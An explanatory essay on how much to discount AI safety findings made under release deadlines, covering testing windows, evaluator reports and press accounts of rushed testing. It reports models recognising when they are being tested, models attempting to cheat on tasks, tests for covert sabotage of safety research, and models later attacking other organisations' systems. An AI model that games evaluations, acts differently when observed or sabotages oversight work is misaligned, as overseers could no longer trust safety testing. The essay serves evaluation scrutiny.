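# How much to discount AI safety findings made under a release deadline

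## What a safety finding claims and how a deadline can weaken it

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test each new AI model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before they release it. They check, for example, whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it misleads its users. A dangerous ability or behaviour, or a safeguard that fails, counts as a hazard if it would matter to the decision to release. When the tests find no hazard, the company says so. This statement, made before the public has the model, is a pre-release safety finding. Outsiders cannot check it until they have the model, so until then it may be most of what they know.

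In 2024 and 2025, staff and outside evaluators said that developers had compressed some safety tests into days to meet a launch date. A finding from tests rushed in this way may well be true, and the tests are probably still some evidence for it, but they must be weaker evidence than the same tests done without time pressure. The discount is how much less confident a reader should be in the finding after taking the conditions of testing into account. Estimating it does not require showing that anyone lied.

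### From a late checkpoint to launch

While a model is in training, engineers save copies of it at intervals. These copies are called checkpoints, or "snapshots" at Anthropic. Testing usually begins on checkpoints from before the end of training and finishes on the version the company means to release, though some results come only from an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, reports that the model tended to refuse questions in several of the biology tests. Refusals hide the ability being tested, so the testers took some scores from an earlier "helpful-only" checkpoint without the usual safeguards.

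Most of the early work is capability testing, which measures what someone who wanted to do harm could do with the model. Some of these tests are automated. To test GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) assembled more than 100 public hacking puzzles, gave the model a computer loaded with common attack tools, and counted how many puzzles it solved. The score in such a test depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, retries or further training. Tests that involve people are slower. In one Anthropic exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts then graded the plans.

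Testers also examine the safeguards, which include the model's training to refuse harmful requests and the separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous exchanges. They try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a refusal. In red-teaming, experts go further and improvise ways to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic's panel included specialists in virology and chemical defence, who developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). However, the label "red-teaming" can cover quite different amounts of work. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused difficult prompts from red-teaming earlier models instead of having people attack the new one directly. Its reason was that models still did badly enough on the old prompts for the results to be informative.

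A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation, such as METR, Apollo Research or a government institute, that tests a developer's models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says these evaluators can check the developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. They depend on the developer for access. The testing window is the period between a tester's first access and the deadline for results. The working time is the expert hours and computing that testers actually use within that window, and it can be much less than the window allows.

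Someone must then make a decision based on these findings. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company's subject experts write up their findings, collect comments from colleagues, and pass the material to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who determines what it means for the company's risk assessment. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). After the decision, the developer reports the tests and their results in a system card, normally published on the day of release.

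These stages overlap, and not all developers run them in the same order, but they all have to end by the launch date. If the checkpoint arrives late and the launch date doesn't move, there is less time for testing or review.

### What "found safe" can mean

When a company says "we tested it and found it safe", the least it can mean is that somebody ran a test and the model passed. Given 12 attempts at each hacking puzzle, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. These figures describe only what happened on a particular set of puzzles, so they are correct if the record is accurate. A "pass" here means a result that indicates no hazard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, at one point uses the word in the opposite sense, for a model that does well on a dangerous task.

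OpenAI judged that GPT-4.5 did not advance real-world hacking enough to reach the company's threshold for medium risk. This is a claim that the model lacks an ability, and the puzzle scores alone cannot support it. It also assumes that the puzzles resemble real attacks, that the testers drew out the model's best work, and that a determined user with better tools would not do much better. OpenAI conceded that the last assumption might not hold when it called its results probable lower bounds on what GPT-4.5 could do, because better tools or elicitation might raise them substantially. It says the same about one-off capability tests in the 2026 framework. Lower bounds are poor support for a claim that an ability is absent, which needs an upper bound. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the reasoning flaws that reviewers of safety arguments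 look for, and concluding that a model lacks an ability merely because it passed a safety test is an example of that flaw.

The largest claim is that the release as a whole carries acceptable risk. This can be true even if the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but released it because it believes that classifiers, access controls and other protections keep the risk low. To defend this claim, a developer needs good evidence, for every serious hazard, either that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards will hold against people who try to defeat them. The developer must also estimate how likely and how bad the remaining harm would be, and decide how much harm is tolerable, which no test can determine.

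Aviation and nuclear power companies set out arguments of this kind in full as safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as something the company is still working towards, and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

Public statements easily blur the difference between these claims. OpenAI wrote at the start of the GPT-4.5 system card that its evaluations "did not find any significant increase in safety risk" compared with existing models. Taken literally, this describes what the evaluations found, but many readers probably took it as a judgment on whether the model was safe to release.

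### When a pass is evidence

Readers need a rule for when a pass supports the larger claims. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2026) offers one, which she calls the severity requirement. The data must agree with the claim, and it must be very likely that the claim would have done worse in the test if it were false. A pass therefore supports a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed a flaw if there was one.

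How severe a test is depends on the claim being tested. Suppose one surveyor spends five minutes in a house, and another spends a day there, lifting the floorboards and testing the wiring. Both report no defects, and both may be right. But the first surveyor would almost certainly have written the same report if the wiring were dangerous, so that report is almost no evidence that the wiring is safe. It is some evidence that the roof is sound, since even a five-minute visitor would notice a hole in it. Likewise, a hurried test of an AI model can be decent evidence against a crude hazard that shows up in the first hour, but almost none against one that takes a week of elicitation to bring out.

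Mayo's *How My Book Begins* (2019) uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for the extreme case, in which a method was practically certain to produce agreement with the claim and had little or no chance of finding the flaw. Mayo's *Severity* (2019) sets out the positive half of the principle. If a test was highly capable of finding a flaw and found none, the pass is real evidence that the flaw is absent. Scepticism about hurried testing therefore does not justify dismissing safety tests in general.

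She also warns against a subtler error: taking a result as good evidence for a claim merely because the result fits one rival claim much worse. GPT-4.5's low score on professional puzzles is strong evidence that it could not solve most of them with the tools OpenAI gave it. The score is much weaker evidence about what the model might do with better tools, or after further training by someone with bad intentions. The safety claim could be false in either of these ways, so each needs its own test.

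A poorly tested claim can still be probable. The house with the five-minute survey may be sound, and most buyers would have had some opinion of it before the surveyor came. Severity measures how well someone has probed a claim, and Mayo insists that it is not the probability that the claim is true. Estimating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely the hazard was before anyone ran the test.

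Some statisticians reject the idea that a test's severity should count once the results are in. Mayo's paper is in part a reply to van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who compare two hypotheses by how probable each makes the observed data, and who accept that the test's severity doesn't change the verdict on their method. The dispute makes little practical difference for a simple pass, because their method also requires the miss rate, which is the probability that a model with the hazard would pass (one minus the detection probability). If the miss rate is close to 100%, a pass should not change either side's view of whether the model has the hazard.

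### How a deadline gets in

Schedule pressure exists when a launch date limits testing or makes an unwelcome result harder to act on. Either can weaken a finding on its own.

A deadline can weaken a safety finding most obviously by making testers look for less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the access that outside evaluators get, argues that more time lets evaluators design tests for the specific model, then rerun, adapt and debug them, and so miss fewer dangerous abilities. Debugging matters because a fault in the set-up of a capability test often makes the model look safer than it is. If the model's tools don't work, it fails the task, and testers record the failure as a pass on safety. Even developers can take time to find such problems. Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview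 card that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation process, and that these had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

Charnock and colleagues point out that extra time also reduces false alarms. A hurried warning is therefore worth rechecking too, although the company has a strong incentive to do that.

A deadline can also change how people interpret their results. On a test of Mythos 5.1's ability to run influence campaigns, the version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a risk threshold. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Those reasons are sensible, and nothing suggests that a launch date influenced them. But the example shows how much a conclusion can depend on judgement as well as the score. That dependence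 is growing, as Anthropic says its assessments of ability rely more and more on opinion as models outgrow the tests that gave clear numbers.

Once a launch date is set, a worrying result means a delay, so colleagues rightly check it for errors, but nobody has a pressing reason to check a reassuring result as hard, because it lets work continue. Each step may be defensible, but the process as a whole becomes more likely to end in a pass, whether or not the hazard is there. Some rules have the opposite effect. OpenAI, for instance, says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Such a rule is most useful when time is short, provided people still apply it then.

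A deadline can weaken a safety finding even if no one intends to mislead. Mayo observes that people are often uninterested in finding flaws in ideas they like, and sometimes resist it. She quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who asked scientists not only to avoid lying but to bend over backwards to show how they might be wrong. That takes time, and a deadline leaves less of it. For Mayo, sincerely trying to find the flaws is not enough, because what matters is whether the method could have found them.

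The discount for a deadline applies even if the reader believes everything the developer reports, because rushed tests can miss problems. Doubts about the developer's honesty are a separate reason to trust the finding less. A candid developer makes the discount easier to estimate by describing the limits of its tests. OpenAI noted in the GPT-4.5 card, for example, that testing a model only after training has finished lets outside evaluators give only limited assurances. Such an admission doesn't change the chance that the tests missed something.

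## Establish how long the model was tested

How far to discount a finding depends first on how much time the testers had. Developers have no standard way of reporting this. Some give dates, some give only a number of days and some give neither, so readers usually have to work out the testing window by comparing the developer's system card with the outside evaluators' own reports. The dates in these documents are mostly for the outside evaluators' tests, not the developer's own. For example, OpenAI says it ran automated tests for dangerous abilities throughout GPT-4.5's training and again on the launched model, but it doesn't give dates for them.

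### Six facts to write down

For each tester, a reader needs the dates of first access, the last result and the launch, as well as the checkpoint tested, the staff and computing used, and any planned tests the tester dropped. A reader can start with the system card, which usually names the outside testers. Each tester's own report is often a better source for the other details.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, gave an unusually full account of its testing timeline in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and a second on November 7. OpenAI told METR on November 11 to treat the second as final, but warned the next day that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report on November 14.

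METR describes all this as an evaluation over two weeks. The draft came ten days after METR first had access, and publication came 15 days after first access, on November 19, according to the list of past evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But METR collected its main results after the bug warning, so the ones in the draft came from the last two or three of those ten days. "Two weeks" fairly describes the length of the whole project, but not how long METR spent on those measurements.

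The early days were still useful because METR found seven broken or unfair tasks while studying the early checkpoint's failures. Leaving them out raised the final model's time horizon, METR's headline measure, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. A tester who gets only the final model has to do this debugging in the same few days as the measurements.

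METR reports some of the work its staff did, but not how many hours they spent on it. They checked 385 runs on METR's two main sets of tasks for cheating. They also allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, the most METR had ever allowed. The model gained little after the first 5 million, so allowing more tokens probably would not have changed the result much.

Evaluators rarely list the tests they dropped, so the best clues are in their caveats and in comparisons with their earlier reports. METR had examined whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside OpenAI, but did not do so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It said it had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and that a convincing assessment might need much closer work with the developer. It also didn't complete an exact comparison between its testing software and OpenAI's, for what it calls infrastructure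 reasons. A reader should record both gaps, even though neither proves that the testing was rushed, because METR's finding doesn't cover what it left out.

### Access time and working time

METR had GPT-4.5 for seven days but probably spent much less time than that testing it, since OpenAI describes the work as "quick experiments". METR ran them on an earlier checkpoint, using software it had tuned for a different model, and compared the results with figures OpenAI supplied.

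Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published windows for outside testers and serves as an index to the original documents. Chen produced it with an AI model, made spot checks and corrections, and tells readers to go to the originals for verified information. Chen also warns that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of testing. For example, the US government's AI testing centre had a one-week window for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the documented part of the centre's red-teaming took "at least 2–3 days".

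The gap was smaller for GPT-5. METR got its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the release on August 7, but it delivered preliminary results on August 1 and describes its work as taking three weeks. The last week may have been valuable to OpenAI, which had time to read the results and act on them. That week should count as testing only if METR kept working, and Chen found no public information on whether METR kept its access.

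Several other dates can be mistaken for the testing window. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but that date doesn't show when they got access to the model. OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024, but the model came out on May 13, so almost half of that period fell after the release. An evaluator's publication date can also mislead. METR published its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on April 4, 2025, more than a month after the model's February release, but Chen quotes METR as saying it did most of the work in one week.

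System cards also change after launch. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it on three later dates that month. One revision corrected health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted, and another added a reference to results from updated versions of the alignment tests. Without the change log at the top, someone reading the card in October could easily mistake the revised results for pre-release ones, and not every developer keeps such a log.

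### Two lengths for the o3 tests

Sources sometimes give different lengths for the same work. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models it released in April 2025, says that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR's own report, as Chen quotes it, says the work took place "over only three weeks".

The two figures could differ even if both OpenAI and METR were being honest. Fifteen working days are exactly three weeks, or OpenAI may have counted only the days of access while METR included the analysis afterwards. The two statements don't settle which is right, so it is sensible to record a range of 15 to 21 days. A conclusion that holds at only one end of that range is probably too fragile to rely on.

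METR's opinion of the testing time matters more than the exact number of weeks. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR cautioned that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time and had "only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds". A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected the model to score higher with more effort to elicit its abilities. It added that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risk.

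OpenAI's summary of METR's report includes the 15 days and repeats the GPT-4.5 card's caution about testing only after training has finished, but it leaves out METR's complaint that the time was too short. That omission is a good reason to read the evaluator's report as well, even when the system card's summary seems fair.

The o3 window was also two or three times as long as METR's windows for o1-preview and GPT-4.5. METR still thought it was short, perhaps because a more capable model takes longer to test properly. METR had six days with o3's predecessor, o1-preview, and reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. A window is not necessarily adequate just because it is longer than the last one.

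Even when a developer says outside testers received the final model, a particular result may have come from an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI, for example, says it gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but that METR evaluated "earlier checkpoints".

### Apollo declines to assess Opus 4.6

The clearest case of an evaluator deciding that it could not learn enough in time involves Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, 2026. Apollo Research tests whether models pursue goals of their own and deceive people about it. According to Anthropic, Apollo received one early checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, and another on Monday, January 26. Its preliminary tests found no flagrant cases of the model acting against its developers' intentions. However, the model often said that it was being tested, so it might not have behaved as well in ordinary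 use.

Apollo concluded that it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model, and that these would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In their summary for the system card, Apollo and Anthropic wrote that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

A reader should take Apollo at its word and record this as no result. Readers could easily mistake "did not find any instances of egregious misalignment" for a pass, and a bare list of the organisations that tested Opus 4.6 would encourage that mistake. Anthropic deserves some credit for printing the statement in full.

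The launch date alone may not have prevented an assessment. The model's awareness of being tested was the immediate obstacle, and Apollo does not say that it asked for more time and was refused. But Apollo says it needed time for new experiments, and Anthropic released the model 12 days after Apollo first had access. According to Chen, Apollo had even less time to work.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did report on the same model after testing an early snapshot for only three working days. It found no case of Opus 4.6 sabotaging AI safety research in its tests, and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version. It could probably work this fast because its question was narrow and it already had the tests. It ran a limited number of scenarios, examined no other route to harm, and acknowledged that a model might sabotage research only rarely or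 only when confident it wouldn't be caught.

Both testers also found signs that the model could tell it was being tested. In Apollo's tests, the model often remarked on being tested, while the UK institute counted such remarks in just 2.3% of interactions. But when the institute asked Opus 4.6 which of two conversations was a test, the model was right 80% of the time. Differences between the tests could easily explain these results. The institute had three days, which was enough time to report the problem but not to solve it.

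### Windows from o1-preview to late 2026

The best-dated record from late 2026 is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to this OpenAI model on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated launch candidates on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later. During testing, SecureBio found that one early variant, which ran without the separate classifiers, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused such requests throughout. The 18 days between access and the final report were enough for SecureBio to find a weakness, report it and test the fix.

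There is less information on how long other recent models were tested. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and lists the kinds of access it had, including the final checkpoint and the model's raw reasoning, but gives no dates. For GPT-6 Astra, the software company MindStudio says on its blog that Apollo had roughly three days. This claim is second-hand, so it needs to be checked before anyone relies on it.

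Outside testers sometimes get no time with a model before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute got no early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, although it had tested Mythos 5. Anthropic had recently paused some outside hacking tests after a security failure, but eWeek leaves open why Anthropic treated the two models differently. Outsiders did test Mythos 5.1 in other ways, and Anthropic says METR's findings agreed with its own judgement that the risk from automated AI research was low.

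An evaluator can have access to a model but no time to test the safeguards it is released with. In April 2026 the UK institute found a problem with GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own red-teaming confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Outside evaluators therefore had effectively no time to check that the released safeguards worked, even though SecureBio had spent eight days on the same model's biology risks.

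The table below gives the testing windows for individual outside testers. Weekday counts include the first and last days, ignore public holidays, and assume "days" means calendar days unless the source specifies working days. "Via Chen" marks figures that Chen quotes or takes from the original documents.

| Model and launch | Tester | Testing window | Weekdays | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
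| o1-preview, Sep 12, 2024 | METR | Sep 3–9 (6 days) | 5 | Pre-release model | METR, via Chen |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 27, 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | Earlier checkpoint | OpenAI |
| o3, Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days or "three weeks" | About 11–15 | Earlier checkpoints | OpenAI; METR, via Chen |
| GPT-5, Aug 7, 2025 | METR | Jul 10–Aug 1 (22 days) | 17 | Pre-release checkpoint | METR, via Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 29, 2025 | UK institute | From Sep 22 (under a week) | 5 at most | Early snapshot | Anthropic, via Chen |
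| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | Nov 4–14 (10 days to draft) | 9 | Two checkpoints, the second final | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 24, 2025 | UK institute | 8 days from Nov 13 | 6 | Not given | Anthropic, via Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 5, 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 | Early snapshot | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 5, 2026 | Apollo | From Jan 24, end not given | Unknown | Two checkpoints, no formal assessment | Anthropic |
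| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | Apr 2–9 (8 days) | 6 | Two pre-release checkpoints | OpenAI, via Chen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Jun 2026 | METR | Not given | Unknown | Final checkpoint and a version without safeguards | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sep 3, 2026 | Apollo | Roughly 3 days, unconfirmed | 3 at most | Not given | MindStudio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | UK institute | No early access | 0 | None | eWeek |
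| GPT-6.2 Astra, Nov 17, 2026 | SecureBio | Oct 26–Nov 13 (18 days) | 15 | One checkpoint, several safeguard settings | SecureBio |

Testing windows have not shrunk steadily. METR's grew from six days for o1-preview to about three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to ten days for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a smaller step up from its predecessor. SecureBio had more than twice as long with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-5.5. The UK institute had under a week with Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6 and no early access to Mythos 5.1, but four Claude models are too few to establish a trend.

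The kind of access matters as well as its length. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation" than with earlier models. The extra days may therefore explain only part of the improvement in evaluation between o3 and GPT-5.

### How much time is enough

Two documents from 2025 suggest testing for at least 20 business days, or four working weeks. According to Chen, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls this minimum "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard for evaluations, describes it as "often necessary" for substantially new systems. None of the documented windows in the table is that long. The longest is GPT-5's, with 17 weekdays between first access and preliminary results. That window would exceed 20 days only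 if METR had kept testing almost until launch day.

Neither text makes a shorter test illegal. The EU's AI Act is binding, but the Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign can try to show this by other means. Signatories do take on the Code's commitments, but the wording "appropriate for most" lets them argue that a particular risk or method needs less time. The sentence is about evaluation in general, so a developer could probably also count weeks of testing by its own staff. Giving an outside institute only three days therefore doesn't by itself breach the Code.

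AEF-1 has no legal force of its own and binds only the evaluators and developers who choose to follow it. Its phrase "often necessary" is closer to advice than to a rule. It also refers to substantially new systems, which affects how to read the table. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, so a ten-day window is easier to defend for that model than for one with a new design or a large jump in ability.

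A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. Developers may therefore feel more pressure to cooperate than the word "voluntary" suggests.

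"Up to" 30 days sets a maximum, so access three days before release would also satisfy the provision. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, which looks similar to the European figure. The provision covers when the government can see a model and does not guarantee any amount of testing. It gives no time to private evaluators such as METR or Apollo.

Twenty business days is best used as a rough yardstick. Neither the Code nor AEF-1, as quoted, presents it as the point at which tests become reliable, and a well-prepared team can learn more in one week than an unprepared team in four. A much shorter window is a reason to ask what the testers left out, but testers who had the full twenty days may still have done very little work.

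### When nobody gives the dates

Chen includes only models with a specific or approximate testing window, and warns that these models may not represent the industry. The missing windows could be shorter, since a developer has little reason to advertise that it gave testers three days. They could also be longer, since an evaluator with too little time has good reason to say so, to stop readers from relying too heavily on its results. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

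Confidentiality agreements can make it harder to tell why a report omits testing dates. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no detailed dates, and METR worked under an agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the report before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. It had published detailed dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same kind of agreement, so the agreement may not be why they are missing here. The dates would still have been useful, because METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat, and METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Readers cannot tell whether a few more weeks of testing would have produced a robust estimate.

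When the length of testing is not disclosed, the table suggests a plausible range of about three to 17 weekdays for an outside tester who had any access. A reader should use this range rather than the shortest disclosed length or the 20-day benchmark, though the true figure could lie outside it. There is no such range for testing by a developer's own staff, and employees' accounts to the press are often the only evidence of how long that testing lasted.

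## Weigh the reports that testing was rushed

The main evidence that OpenAI hurried its safety tests comes from two newspaper reports. The Washington Post reported on its GPT-4o model in July 2024, and the Financial Times reported on newer models in April 2025. Both reports rely heavily on anonymous sources. Lawyers suing OpenAI have since repeated the Post's story so often that it can look like many separate accounts.

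### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, which would power ChatGPT. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through a new set of tests to meet that date, according to a Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal. The article cited three people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Testers fitted the work into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three said the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and that "we basically failed at the process."

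The week covered only part of OpenAI's safety testing, the tests under its Preparedness Framework, which deals with catastrophic risks. OpenAI defined those as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. Outside red-teamers had been testing GPT-4o since March, and OpenAI's system card lists self-harm, bias and misinformation among their subjects. Later accounts often omit this distinction. For example, the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) reported that OpenAI had condensed "its safety testing" into a week.

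OpenAI's most detailed defence came from a representative of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously. He confirmed that the evaluations took one week and said this was enough to complete them, though he admitted the timing had been "squeezed". He had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

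The team also began dry runs a few weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived, and it booked human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that the group would have limited time to analyse them. That warning was sensible, but it means the reviewers, like the testers, were short of time.

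OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said the company had tested extensively, both internally and externally, had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* supports the claim about features, reporting that OpenAI had postponed the model's voice functions until the autumn because safety tests were still going on.

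The fallback plan makes the party look less damning. If OpenAI was going to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests found, it could send invitations without assuming that the newest version would pass. The invitation is good evidence that nobody expected the launch date to move, but it does little to show that anybody had decided the test results in advance.

The Post says many employees thought the model would pass, though they were dismayed to see OpenAI treat its new procedure as an afterthought. They knew the model, so their expectation is some evidence that GPT-4o lacked the catastrophic abilities in question. It doesn't show that a week of testing would have revealed those abilities if the employees were wrong.

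### "Just days" for newer models

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) made a broader accusation. Goldbach, a blogger, copied out the article in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025). Summaries in The Decoder (*Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*) and Windows Central (*OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*) match the copy on the main facts.

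Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said it had become less thorough, with too little time and money to find and reduce risks. OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its latest models. Some testers of o3, which was then about to launch, had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4, which launched in 2023, had six months, and one of them said they discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months. A person testing o3 called the new approach "reckless" and said demand for the technology made the company "want it out faster".

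The article also says that some of OpenAI's safety tests used checkpoints that the company went on to improve before release. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice" to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI had also committed to testing customised versions, which means training a model further on specialised material, such as virology data, to see how dangerous a determined person could make it. According to the Financial Times, the company had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model, and had never reported such results for newer models like o1 and o3-mini.

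OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work. It said there was no agreed way to do the further training, that its methods were the best it could manage, and that its reports described them openly. It called the checkpoints "basically identical" to the released models and said it had tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

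The contrast between six months and a few days needs careful interpretation. GPT-4 came out two years before the article, and testing windows had shrunk well before 2025. The GPT-4o tests took a week in May 2024, and METR had only six days with o1-preview that September. The article therefore describes a practice that was already about eleven months old, though it may have spread to more testers since. The six months with GPT-4 also probably included a good deal of work that later teams could reuse, such as designing the tests. The windows for o3 seem to have varied a lot too. METR had at least 15 days, while the Financial Times reports that some testers had less than a week but doesn't say how many.

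### Grade the claims one at a time

An anonymous source may be right about how long a test took but wrong about why, so it makes more sense to judge each claim separately than to decide whether to trust the person.

A source's position matters most, because "familiar with" a matter can describe someone who ran the tests or someone who only heard about them. The Financial Times says that one of its sources was testing o3 and another had tested GPT-4. Testers know how long they had the model, so their word on that is strong evidence. They are less likely to know how long other groups had, or how many automated tests OpenAI had already run. The GPT-4 tester's claim that OpenAI is "just not prioritising public safety at all" is an inference about other people's motives, and readers can give it much less weight than the report of the two months.

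The number of sources is also weaker evidence than it seems. Eight people who each saw a different part of the testing are much better evidence than one person who saw it and seven colleagues who heard about it secondhand. The reports don't make clear how much each source saw directly, and some of the Post's three sources may also be among the eight. Reporters also look for people with complaints, so neither group is a representative sample of opinion inside OpenAI.

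Both sides have motives to slant their accounts. Safety staff and outside evaluators generally want more time and more influence over releases, some former employees left unhappy, and OpenAI has a product to sell. The most believable statements are therefore those that go against the speaker's interests. Critics who only wanted to hurt the company would probably not have volunteered that they expected GPT-4o to pass. The preparedness representative had reason to defend his team's work, but he called the process "just not the best way to do it" and said the team had agreed, "Let's not do it again."

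A named critic is easier to check, but only if that person saw the events. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, and the Post quotes him in its story about GPT-4o. But Saunders had resigned in February 2024, about three months before that model's launch. His remark supports the idea that OpenAI habitually rushed safety work, but it isn't direct evidence about the week in May. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was talking about the company's culture, and he had led a different safety team.

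Later resignations also raised objections that didn't depend on how long testing took. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that an employee named Robinson criticised OpenAI for releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. In the Financial Times article, the figures for testing time all came from anonymous people, not from the two named critics, former OpenAI researchers Steven Adler and Daniel Kokotajlo.

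Documents are better evidence than recollections because nobody can adjust them to fit later events. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes e-mails, seen by its reporters, in which two employees warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told the employees that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The e-mails show that staff gave these warnings months before some of those models attacked other organisations' systems. But they concern the security of the tests and date from well after the GPT-4o and o3 launches, so they can't show how long either model was tested.

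OpenAI's own 2025 publications support part of what the eight anonymous sources said, so a reader can accept that part without trusting them. OpenAI's system cards mention "near-final" versions, and its o3 card says that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints. The Decoder found that the o3-mini safety report gives a result for a further-trained GPT-4o on one biology task, but none for newer models.

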